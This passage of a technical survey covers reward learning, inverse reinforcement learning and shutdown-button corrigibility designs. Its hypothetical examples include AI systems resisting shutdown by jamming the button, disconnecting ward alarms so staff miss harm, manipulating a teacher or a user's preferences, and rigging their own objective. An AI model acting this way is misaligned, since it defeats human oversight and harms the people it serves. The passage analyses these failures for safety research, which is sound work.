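The process is influenceable because the coin alone doesn't determine the objective. If the coin lands heads, the system ends up with white's objective or its opposite, depending on what it did earlier.

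Now suppose there is no such action, but a programmer has reversed the rewards. On heads the system plays white and gets a point if white fails to win, and on tails it plays black and gets a point if white wins. It will lose on purpose, as before. But its objective now depends only on the coin, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. Both systems play the same way, but the definition excludes only the one that chose its objective.

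### When a system wastes reward under every objective

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every objective under consideration. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor. If asking the mother costs 1 point under both objectives, the child compares 10 − 1 = 9 points for asking her with 1 point for asking the father, and asks her. But that choice scores 9 under R_B, where the alternative scores 10, and 0 under R_D, where the alternative scores 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

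They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of it would make the best policy do so. The proof starts from two actions, a and a′, that lead to different expected objectives, and constructs a relabelling with these scores:

| Relabelled objective | Score for a | Score for a′ |
|---|---|---|
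| The one the system expects after a | 1 | 2 |
| The one the system expects after a′ | −1 | 0 |

In both rows, a′ scores one point more than a. But the system scores each action by the objective that action leads to, so it compares 1 for a with 0 for a′ and takes a.

The theorem means that a riggable process can look harmless with the objectives its designers have in mind and fail badly with others. It does not protect against a reversed sign, however, because "every objective" means every candidate in the process, and in a negated process the candidates are −R_B and −R_D. An unriggable process then guarantees only that the system does not waste any of the reversed reward.

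### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell a system to maximise whatever objective somebody writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write the note itself, so the process is riggable. If they instead tell it to maximise the objective the envelope would have contained had they never switched the system on, forging a note doesn't help it, because the forgery isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

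The general version uses a default policy π, which the designers choose. In each environment, the objective gets the probability it would have had if the system had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The formula still contains the original process ρ, so if ρ outputs −R wherever it should output R, the counterfactual version does too. The paper does not discuss this consequence. If a sign error would have put the wrong objective in the envelope, the system will work out that objective and pursue it.

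The team tested the construction in a small grid. The money that satisfies R_B lies one square north of the starting point, and the stethoscope that satisfies R_D lies one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 points, and a system that has asked neither parent assigns each objective a probability of ½. The default policy walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual learner's correct objective is whatever she would say. The team trained both learners with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup.

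| What the parents will say | Standard learner, by its own reckoning | Standard learner, by the mother's objective | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both learners know that the mother will say banker. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money, while the standard learner spends four extra turns walking to her and back to have her say it. When both parents would say doctor, the standard learner avoids asking. It keeps even odds on banker and doctor and takes the money, which it values at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the value under the correct objective is −0.1.

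In the third row, the standard learner asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the learner collects the wrong item and gets −0.3. Otherwise it gets 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability. Its overall average is 2.45.

These results show that the construction removes the incentive to ask pointless questions or avoid awkward ones. The experiment cannot test whether the mother is right, because it scores both learners by her answer.

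The team did not test a reversed learner, but the rules of the grid determine what a perfect one would do. Suppose the mother would say banker and the counterfactual learner pursues −R_B. Each turn now gives +0.1 and reaching the money gives −9.9, so the best plan is to wander for the full ten turns an episode allows. This scores −1.0 on the intended objective, lower than anything in the table. The learner has no incentive to manipulate either parent, and its learning process is as uninfluenceable as before.

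### Manipulation and correctness

Armstrong and colleagues did not mean the two properties to guarantee a good objective. *Learning and manipulating learning* assesses whether a learning process is bad, and leaves aside whether the resulting objective or behaviour is flawed. In the paper's words, '"how to learn" precedes "what to learn"'. This order is reasonable, because if a system can write its own objective, its incentives will lead it to override even careful choices about what it should learn.

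The post's own example shows that the first step does little to ensure that a system learns the right objective. A system must learn whether people prefer cake or death, and it meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could ask a guard at random and take the answer as true. This is a proper learning process, even though half the time the system would ask the liar, whose answer negates the objective, and would then serve death to people who want cake.

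The more careful option is to find out which guard is honest and then ask only that one, but this process is riggable. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard is likely to say cake, the system gains by leaving before it is sure who is honest, or by forcing the honest guard to say death. The counterfactual construction fixes this by using what the honest guard would have said if the system had asked immediately. Someone still has to specify "honest guard" correctly, though, and a process can satisfy the definitions even if that specification is wrong.

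A reader commenting on the post argues that the properties do not even prevent manipulation in the ordinary sense. Suppose a system is certain from the start that its objective is to make its teacher smile. Nothing it does can change this objective, so the learning process satisfies the properties, but the system has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The objection is correct because uninfluenceability stops a system from manipulating people to change its objective, but not from manipulating them because its objective rewards the result.

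*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes more precisely what the property achieves. It considers a system that treats the intended objective as an unknown fact and a user's messages as evidence about it. If the messages do not affect the rest of the world or the reward directly, and the intended objective carries no information about how the world works, then the system's only reason to influence the messages is to make them more informative about the intended objective. The system therefore has no incentive to forge or suppress them, but it could still use other undesirable methods, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

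The evidence is useful only if the system interprets it correctly. The designers have to specify the likelihood, which is the probability of each message given each possible objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that the system cannot learn the likelihood from data, because it never observes the intended reward.

Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether its user wants diamonds or rocks, and the user's messages are right nine times in ten. After three messages that all favour diamonds, the odds should be 729 to 1 for diamonds. If the designers have swapped the two likelihoods, the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the user wants rocks, and every further honest message makes it more confident. It still has as much incentive to hear from the user as a correct robot would, because the messages seem equally informative under the swapped likelihoods.

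This makes late corrections difficult. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable process requires that "much be sorted out rigorously in advance". That includes the meaning of words such as "asking" and "parent", and it would have to include the objective's sign. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the system plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process and so has no reason to prevent a change. People who notice a reversed sign could then replace the process from outside.

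### Whether there is a fact to learn

The definition of uninfluenceable assumes that the right objective is already a fact about the environment. Methods that infer people's values from their behaviour usually make the same assumption by treating those values as fixed before the system acts. People who are optimistic about such methods therefore see the property as almost automatic, and find it hard to see why anyone would use a learning process without it.

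Pessimists reply that people construct their deepest values over time by reflecting, so a model that assumes already finished values cause present behaviour will learn the wrong ones. This objection is most plausible for views about how the world should be in the distant future. Narrower preferences, such as wanting to have a nice time or to stay in control of one's AI systems, seem to exist already, and a system could learn about them as facts.

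One answer to the pessimists is that even long-term values already exist implicitly, in whatever procedure a person's brain follows. If values appeared only after long reflection, it would be unclear why anybody should care now where it leads. But people can care about reflecting well without already holding the conclusions they will reach. The pessimists therefore have the better case when different experiences would lead the same person to different conclusions and the system can affect which experiences that person has. A designer could still define the objective by what people would conclude without interference, but this is the counterfactual construction again, and its result depends on the default policy.

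*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who initially scores this at −100 but scores it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time, then its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

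A designer could avoid this by having the system learn Bob's initial preferences and stick to them. These are fixed before the system acts, so the learning process would count as uninfluenceable. If Bob is not a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it leaves him alone. If he already is one, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, which prevents him from returning to his earlier views. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour.

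Two more recent papers address the same problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. It also warns that holding people to their current values could prevent experiences through which values often change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in any single step. These limits would restrain a system that converts Bob quickly, while still allowing his preferences to change. Because the limits depend only on the size and speed of the change, they apply equally to a system that serves his preferences and to one that works against them.

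## Inferring what people want from what they do

When the child asks a parent about careers, the parent answers plainly, and the child's designers have already decided which objective each answer stands for. People seldom state their objectives so clearly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the objective behind a policy, usually a person's, from behaviour. A machine that found the objective could pursue it more skilfully than the person does, or in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

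To infer an objective from behaviour, an IRL method needs a planner, a model of how the person turns wants into actions. Most methods assume that people either always take the best action or are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they take better actions more often. A wrong planner can lead to absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a machine whose planner explains every lapse by impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so the student could write it again.

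### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's objective without knowing the person's planner, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A planner p is any function that takes an objective R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

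An observer can't learn anything about R from this condition alone, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π is compatible with every objective.

The negated planner −p does for each objective what p would do for its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

and whenever (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) fits too.

For example, suppose a nurse always picks the right drug. Let R score the right drug at +1, waiting at 0 and the wrong drug at −1, and let p pick whatever scores highest.

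| Planner | Objective | What the pair predicts | Fits the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (picks the highest score) | R (patients get well) | Right drug | Yes |
| −p (picks the lowest score) | −R (patients get ill) | Right drug | Yes |
| p | −R | Wrong drug | No |
| −p | R | Wrong drug | No |

A nurse who helps patients recover might want them well and be competent, or might want them ill and always choose the action that least serves that goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same action in every situation. Asking doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour. If the nurse says "I want my patients to recover", the second explanation still fits, because the nurse could be trying to tell the truth and failing at that too.

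The incompetent nurse is hard to believe in partly because failing every time takes skill. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) considers two readings of a system that consistently minimises reward. Its measure of intelligence is negative for such a system, but one could equally take the absolute value and treat the system as an intelligent one that wants punishment.

A reversed objective can sometimes explain a person's behavior without assuming they are incompetent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two objectives are exact negatives, and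 Alice acts sensibly under both, given different beliefs. Most people could tell which objective she had by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they would be relying on assumptions they already held about people.

### The three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three more pairs that fit any policy π. The pairs use an indifferent planner p_π, which returns π whatever the objective, and a greedy planner p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate score. In each situation, the objective R_π gives 1 to the action that π takes and 0 to every other action. The last column below follows from these definitions but is not in their paper.

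| Pair | What it implies about the person | What a machine optimising the objective would do |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Wants nothing, and acts this way regardless | Anything, since all actions tie |
| (p_g, R_π) | Wants only to do exactly what they do | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Wants to do anything else, and always fails | Anything except what the person would do |

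The first pair contains the constant objective. The second pair at least produces a machine as good as the nurse, but the third pair produces one that either waits or hands over the wrong drug.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R turns any fitting pair into π in one step, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A few lines of code can turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

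Negating both parts of a pair also adds almost nothing to its length, and may add nothing at all, since a programmer can replace "max" with "min" and write a table of harms instead of a table of benefits. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not (−p, −R), because negation barely changes the complexity of either part.

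Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper criticised an earlier draft for not justifying this assumption, but later found the authors' explanation convincing (NIPS, 2018).

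Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. One could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still make good use of simplicity. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour does contain the person's wants and reasoning, because those produce the behaviour. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, which nobody has proved. But it does not settle whether the nurse wants R or −R, because if (p, R) is the shortest program for the nurse's behaviour, (−p, −R) is equally short or within a few symbols of it.

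### How much a wrong choice can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about corrupted rewards to show how bad this ignorance can be. For any policy a machine might follow, some objective gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. Negation offers a short proof, which is not in their paper. Take an objective R with the widest possible gap G between the values of the best and worst policies. For any policy π,

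regret under R + regret under −R = (max J − J(π)) + (J(π) − min J) = G,

where J is the value under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be G/2 or more.

In the drug example, the gap G is 2. A machine that waits has a regret of 1, half the maximum, whether the nurse wants patients well or ill. A machine that commits to the wrong sign of the objective, like the reversed hospital robot, can have a regret of 2.

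### Assumptions that fix the sign

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot come from observation, just as, Hume argued, what ought to be cannot be derived solely from what is. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

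One way to fix the overall sign of the objective is to assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If the nurse's policy has a higher value than random choice under R, it has a lower value than random choice under −R. Under a constant objective, the two policies have equal value. Assuming that people do strictly better than chance therefore rules out both −R and constant objectives.

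| Assumption about the person | R | −R | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Prefers some outcomes to others | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Does better than chance | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |

Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a constant reward function makes every behaviour optimal, so assuming that a person acts optimally doesn't rule it out.

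Assuming that people do better than chance overall does not determine the sign of every part of their objective. Suppose a woman's objective is the sum of a score for her work and a score for her finances, and she does 5 points better than chance at the first and 2 points better at the second. If a machine negates only the financial part, she still appears to do 3 points better than chance, so the assumption does not rule out the mistaken objective. Assuming that she does better than chance at each part would rule it out. But that assumption would be false for a compulsive gambler who does worse than chance with money, and a machine that relied on it would infer that the gambler wants to lose.

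### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases instead of having designers specify them. They recognised that minimising −R would also explain an optimal person's behaviour. To address this, they tried assuming that the person is close to optimal, and separately tried training the machine first on the person's behaviour in tasks with a known objective. If we know that a nurse wants the patients on one ward to recover, and the nurse picks the right drugs there, we can rule out −p. We can then use p on other wards, provided the nurse plans in the same way everywhere.

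They simulated 12 demonstrators on small grids, including impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and used a neural network as the planner. The middle column below shows the share of the maximum reward a machine earned by optimising the inferred objective, averaged over all 12. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids.

| Where the planner came from | Reward earned (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
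|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learned from tasks with known objectives | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Began as optimal, then learned jointly with the objective | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learned jointly with the objective from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The last method had neither remedy. It predicted behaviour best but inferred an almost worthless objective, so developers who judged the five methods by their predictions would have chosen the worst one. Its reward was 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred objective barely depended on which demonstrator the machine observed. That objective therefore looks more like the constant objective than the inverse, which would have sent the machine to the worst squares and earned a strongly negative score.

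Learning the planner also introduced errors. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known objectives recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that such errors outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the networks of the time. They did not test the methods on real people.

Christiano, in the 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, explains why better prediction of behaviour cannot solve the problem of inferring what people want. With a perfectly accurate model of a person, a machine can only imitate that person. To do better, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that from making the model more accurate. Simple models of error have worked in narrow tasks such as driving to a destination, but Christiano doubts they would work for designing a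 city or running a company.

### What remains uncertain once the planner is fixed

An objective is partially identifiable if several objectives would still fit the data, even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which objectives still fit when the observer knows the planner. Its Boltzmann-rational planner takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β·A(s, a)). A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the value of the best available action, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With β = 1, the drug scores give the following probabilities.

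| Objective | Right drug | Wait | Wrong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −R | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Constant | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Enough observations would distinguish R, −R and a constant reward from one another. In general, two kinds of change to R leave the person's behaviour the same. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing its average. Neither changes how R ranks policies. Since −R reverses that ranking and a constant reward ranks all policies equally, enough observations rule out both, unless R also ranks all policies equally. Skalse and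 colleagues do not state this consequence.

Requiring β to be positive in the planner fixes the sign of R here, but this requirement is itself a normative assumption. In a one-step choice, exp(βR) = exp((−β)(−R)), so a method that allowed negative β could not distinguish R from −R.

An objective learned in one environment can fail in another, even with the right planner. Suppose that patients who get the right drug are equally likely to fall asleep or sit up. An objective that gives +1 in both cases fits the nurse's behaviour as well as one that gives −99 for sleeping and +101 for sitting up, because both average +1. In a hospital where 60% of these patients fall asleep, the second objective averages −19, so a machine that had learned that objective would withhold the drug.

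Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the effects of actions differ at all between two environments, objectives that fit the same behaviour in the first can be as far apart in the second as an objective and its inverse. Extreme scores such as −99 and +101 make this possible, so limiting the size of rewards would reduce the danger. Data from several environments would help too.

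### How wrong the planner can be

Real people are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, but a method that assumes they are can still work. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. A nurse who picks the right drug 40% of the time, waits 35% and picks the wrong drug 25% meets this condition. If a hesitant nurse picks the right drug 40% of the time, waits 50% and picks the wrong drug 10%, the method will infer that waiting is best, even though this nurse does better than chance, averaging 0.3 against 0 for random choice. Better-than-chance behaviour therefore prevents the machine from learning the exact inverse of what the person wants, but doesn't ensure that it learns what they want most. A method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption.

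Some researchers think the degenerate pairs are only a theoretical curiosity, because any sensible prior over planners would exclude them. Another of the NIPS reviewers commented that existing methods aren't guaranteed to find the true reward but still come close enough in performance. These views are largely right about the reward's overall sign. Nobody designing an IRL system seriously considers that people might be perfectly incompetent, and one bit of information is enough to choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R).

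But a prior that excludes perfect incompetence is a normative assumption, so people who hold this view accept Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and dispute its practical importance. The assumption also has to be implemented correctly. If a programmer writes "min" for "max" in the planner, the method will infer −R from good behaviour, and its predictions will be as accurate as before. Excluding the inverse and the constant does not solve the harder problem of partial irrationality, where people disagree about which behaviours are mistakes.

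### Recent work

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 makes planners more realistic by adding assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, and infers the memory limits from behaviour. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) estimates how rational an annotator is likely to be when comparing two answers from a language model, and gives less weight to comparisons where bias is likely. This can reduce the influence of a misleading label, but only negative weights can reverse it.

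*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people whose beliefs and preferences are both unknown. Sometimes an observer can take the objective as known and use it to infer the person's beliefs, as when a player serving in a game gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. This could help with cases like Alice's, where the sign of her objective depended on what she believed about Bob's cards.

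Other results confirm that an observer can infer little from behaviour without such help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero, it can infer their preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound the error in the whole objective.

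*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on systems that learn from an archive of someone's records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but the person prefers a different action in each, as when the nurse wants patients well in one and ill in the other. A method that picks the right action in the first world with probability q can do so in the second with probability at most 1 − q. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however large the archive.

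Two papers question whether there is a single objective to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people often have several competing objectives, and that surveys force them to choose between options they cannot rank. The resulting choices can look like mistakes even if the person is fully rational. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from their society, and preferences as a product of social life rather than its cause. If that is right, the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is less secure than it appears, because what they want may depend on the same social habits that produce their behaviour.

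## Accepting shutdown and correction, whatever the goal

Designers can end up with the wrong objective whether they write it down or have a machine infer it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design systems that let people switch them off or replace their objective, whatever it is. This is hard because almost every objective gives a capable system a reason to resist. A hospital robot can't hand over drugs while it is off, so it loses reward if it is shut down, whether it is rewarded for handing over the right drug or the wrong one. It would lose nothing only if its objective were constant, meaning that every outcome earned the same reward.

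Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives people are unsure of, and a person with a detonator who is ready to destroy it at the first hint of betrayal. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its reason to do so by making it indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

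### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the problem into a list of requirements for a system with a shutdown button. The system maximises an overall utility function U (another name for an objective), and U must:

1. make the system shut down if somebody presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it;
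4. make it build new systems only if those also obey the button;
5. otherwise make it maximise U_N, a function that the programmers supply.

The first four requirements do not mention U_N, and the fifth allows U_N to be any function. Soares and colleagues call U_N "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted", because it is only the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals. If a sign error sets U_N to −R, a robot can meet all five requirements and still hand over the wrong drug whenever nobody presses the button.

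### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

In the model used by Soares and colleagues, the system acts, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. The obvious design scores the run by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. This design fails when one case yields a higher score than the other.

Suppose delivering the right drug is worth 10 points, U_S gives 1 point for shutting down, and there is an even chance that staff will press the hospital robot's button before it delivers. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points. Jamming the button takes time, and the discount on later rewards cuts the delivery's value to 9 points, but the robot is then certain to deliver, so it jams the button. If shutting down gave 30 points instead, the robot would score more when staff pressed the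 button, and it might do something alarming to make sure they did.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a car factory to show how exact the balance has to be. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. Each electric car earns 1 point before or after the press. The agent can use a tenth of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press, and with these values it lobbied for a later one. Raising the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2 points stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

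Utility indifference makes the system calculate the balance itself. It adds a correction f to U_S, which depends on the system's first action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where
f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here E[X | Y, a] is the average of X over the cases in which Y happens after action a. The correction adds the score the system would have expected without the press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The hospital robot then has the following scores.

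| | R (intended) | −R (inverse) | 0 (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best delivery if nobody presses | 10 (right drug) | 10 (wrong drug) | 0 (anything) |
| Correction f | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Shutting down after a press, including f | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of leaving the button alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of jamming the button | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The robots with R and −R both leave the button alone and shut down when somebody presses it. The robot with the constant objective also shuts down on request, but it might jam the button beforehand, since delay doesn't lower its score on that objective.

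Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent system chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it believed nobody would press the button. The proof holds for any U_N, including −R, although they do not discuss this case.

Utility indifference fails the fourth requirement whether the robot has the helpful objective or its negation. Suppose the robot writes software for a fleet of delivery trolleys, and making the trolleys obey the button would delay each delivery by a second. The correction f cancels any loss in U_S from trolleys that ignore the button, so the robot will not accept even a one-second delay to make them obey it.

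Later designs try to fix this. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The system maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N and R_S play the parts of U_N and U_S, and "do" means that the calculation fixes the request from outside, so the system's actions cannot affect it. The system gains nothing by changing the odds of a request, but it does gain by being ready for one, so it builds trolleys that obey. Holtman's design is a safety layer for any utility maximiser, and Holtman proves that it meets all five requirements in a large class of environments without hostile forces. Both designs take the ordinary objective as an input and would take its negation just as readily.

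### Why people press the button

Another flaw in utility indifference has more serious consequences when the objective's sign is wrong. The system scores an action by the cases in which nobody presses the button, so it gains if the button is pressed in the worst-scoring cases. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 points on heads and 0 on tails, so that just watching the toss has an expected score of 5. If the system first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected score rises to 10. For the same reason, the system gains by removing anything that would press the button on heads.

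Hospital staff press the button when patients come to harm, the outcome that scores highest under −R. Suppose the wrong drug harms half the patients who take it, and the reversed robot scores harm at 10 and no harm at 0. Staff press the button in 80% of the cases of harm and in none of the others. Out of 100 patients, 60 cases end without a press, 10 of them with harm, so the average score in those 60 is 10 × 10/60, or about 1.7. The robot therefore disconnects the ward's alarms so that staff never learn of any harm, which raises the average to 5.

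Suppose the robot has the intended objective, and the right drug cures half the patients, for 10 points each, and does nothing for the rest. Staff press the button in 80% of the failures. Out of 100 patients, that leaves 60 cases without a press, and 50 of them are cures, so these cases average 8.3 points. Disconnecting the alarms would lower the average to 5, so the robot leaves them connected. The staff respond differently to R and −R, although the formula treats both in the same way.

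These figures are not in the paper, but Soares and colleagues warn of the general problem. If a system expects people to shut it down after news that is very good under U_N, it has an incentive to change those people so that they won't.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, evaluates actions as if the system could refuse every request, rather than considering only cases without a request. The construction starts with a goal G (a reward function and a discount rate) and changes it in three steps.

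1. **Free refusal.** Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel, such as the shutdown button. Refusing costs nothing, so the system has no reason to spend time or effort on blocking requests.
2. **Myopic reward.** The system now cares only about the reward for its present action. That reward is the action-value under refusal: the total that G would expect if the system took the action, refused any update and then pursued G as well as possible. The system receives the same amount whether it refuses or accepts.
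3. **A bonus for accepting.** The system receives a small extra reward δ if it chooses to accept.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action a in situation s is

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ,
R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q_G(s, a, refuse),

where Q_G is the action-value under the original goal. Any positive δ is enough, because accepting and refusing are otherwise worth exactly the same. The system earns δ for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

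The transformation also removes the incentive to disconnect the alarms. With the wrong drug, the reversed robot expects 5 points under refusal whether or not the alarms work. Disconnecting them takes time, which lowers its expected score to 4.5, so the robot leaves them connected.

Hudson's main theorem covers every basic goal. A goal is basic if its rewards do not depend on what goal the system has now or will have later. For example, "cure patients" is basic, but "cure patients and always keep this goal" is not. If G is basic, any two situations that differ only in the system's goal earn the same reward r. Both earn −r under −G, so −G is also basic. Constant goals are basic too, as is any goal made by permuting G's rewards among outcomes in the outside world. Hudson does not state these cases explicitly.

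For every basic goal G, the theorem guarantees a corrigible system that, until the first request arrives, scores as well on G as a system pursuing G directly. It assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the goal of the system that takes it. Applied to −G, the theorem gives a robot that accepts correction but, until somebody corrects it, hands over wrong drugs as effectively as any robot could.

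The table below shows the rewards for the hospital robot when δ is 1 and jamming the receiver again delays the delivery enough to multiply its value by 0.9.

| Plan | R | After an inner flip | After an outer flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, refuse requests | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Right drug, accept requests | **11** | −9 | −11 |
| Jam the receiver, right drug, accept | 10 | −8 | −10 |
| Wrong drug, refuse requests | −10 | 10 | **10** |
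| Wrong drug, accept requests | −9 | **11** | 9 |
| Jam the receiver, wrong drug, accept | −8 | 10 | 8 |

δ stays positive after an inner flip, so the robot chooses the wrong drug but accepts requests. An outer flip turns the bonus for accepting into a 1-point penalty, so the robot hands over the wrong drug and refuses to stop.

An outer flip damages utility indifference just as much. If the program calculates f as before and then negates the total, shutting down after a press scores −10 and ignoring the press scores −9. Leaving the button alone has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−9) = 0.5, while jamming it scores 9. The robot would therefore jam the button, and would ignore a press if somebody still managed one.

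With a constant objective, δ is the only reward left. The robot accepts requests but has no reason to avoid jamming the receiver, because the delay doesn't reduce its reward. Hudson recommends designing the update channel so that disrupting it always carries at least a small penalty, but a constant objective doesn't penalize anything.

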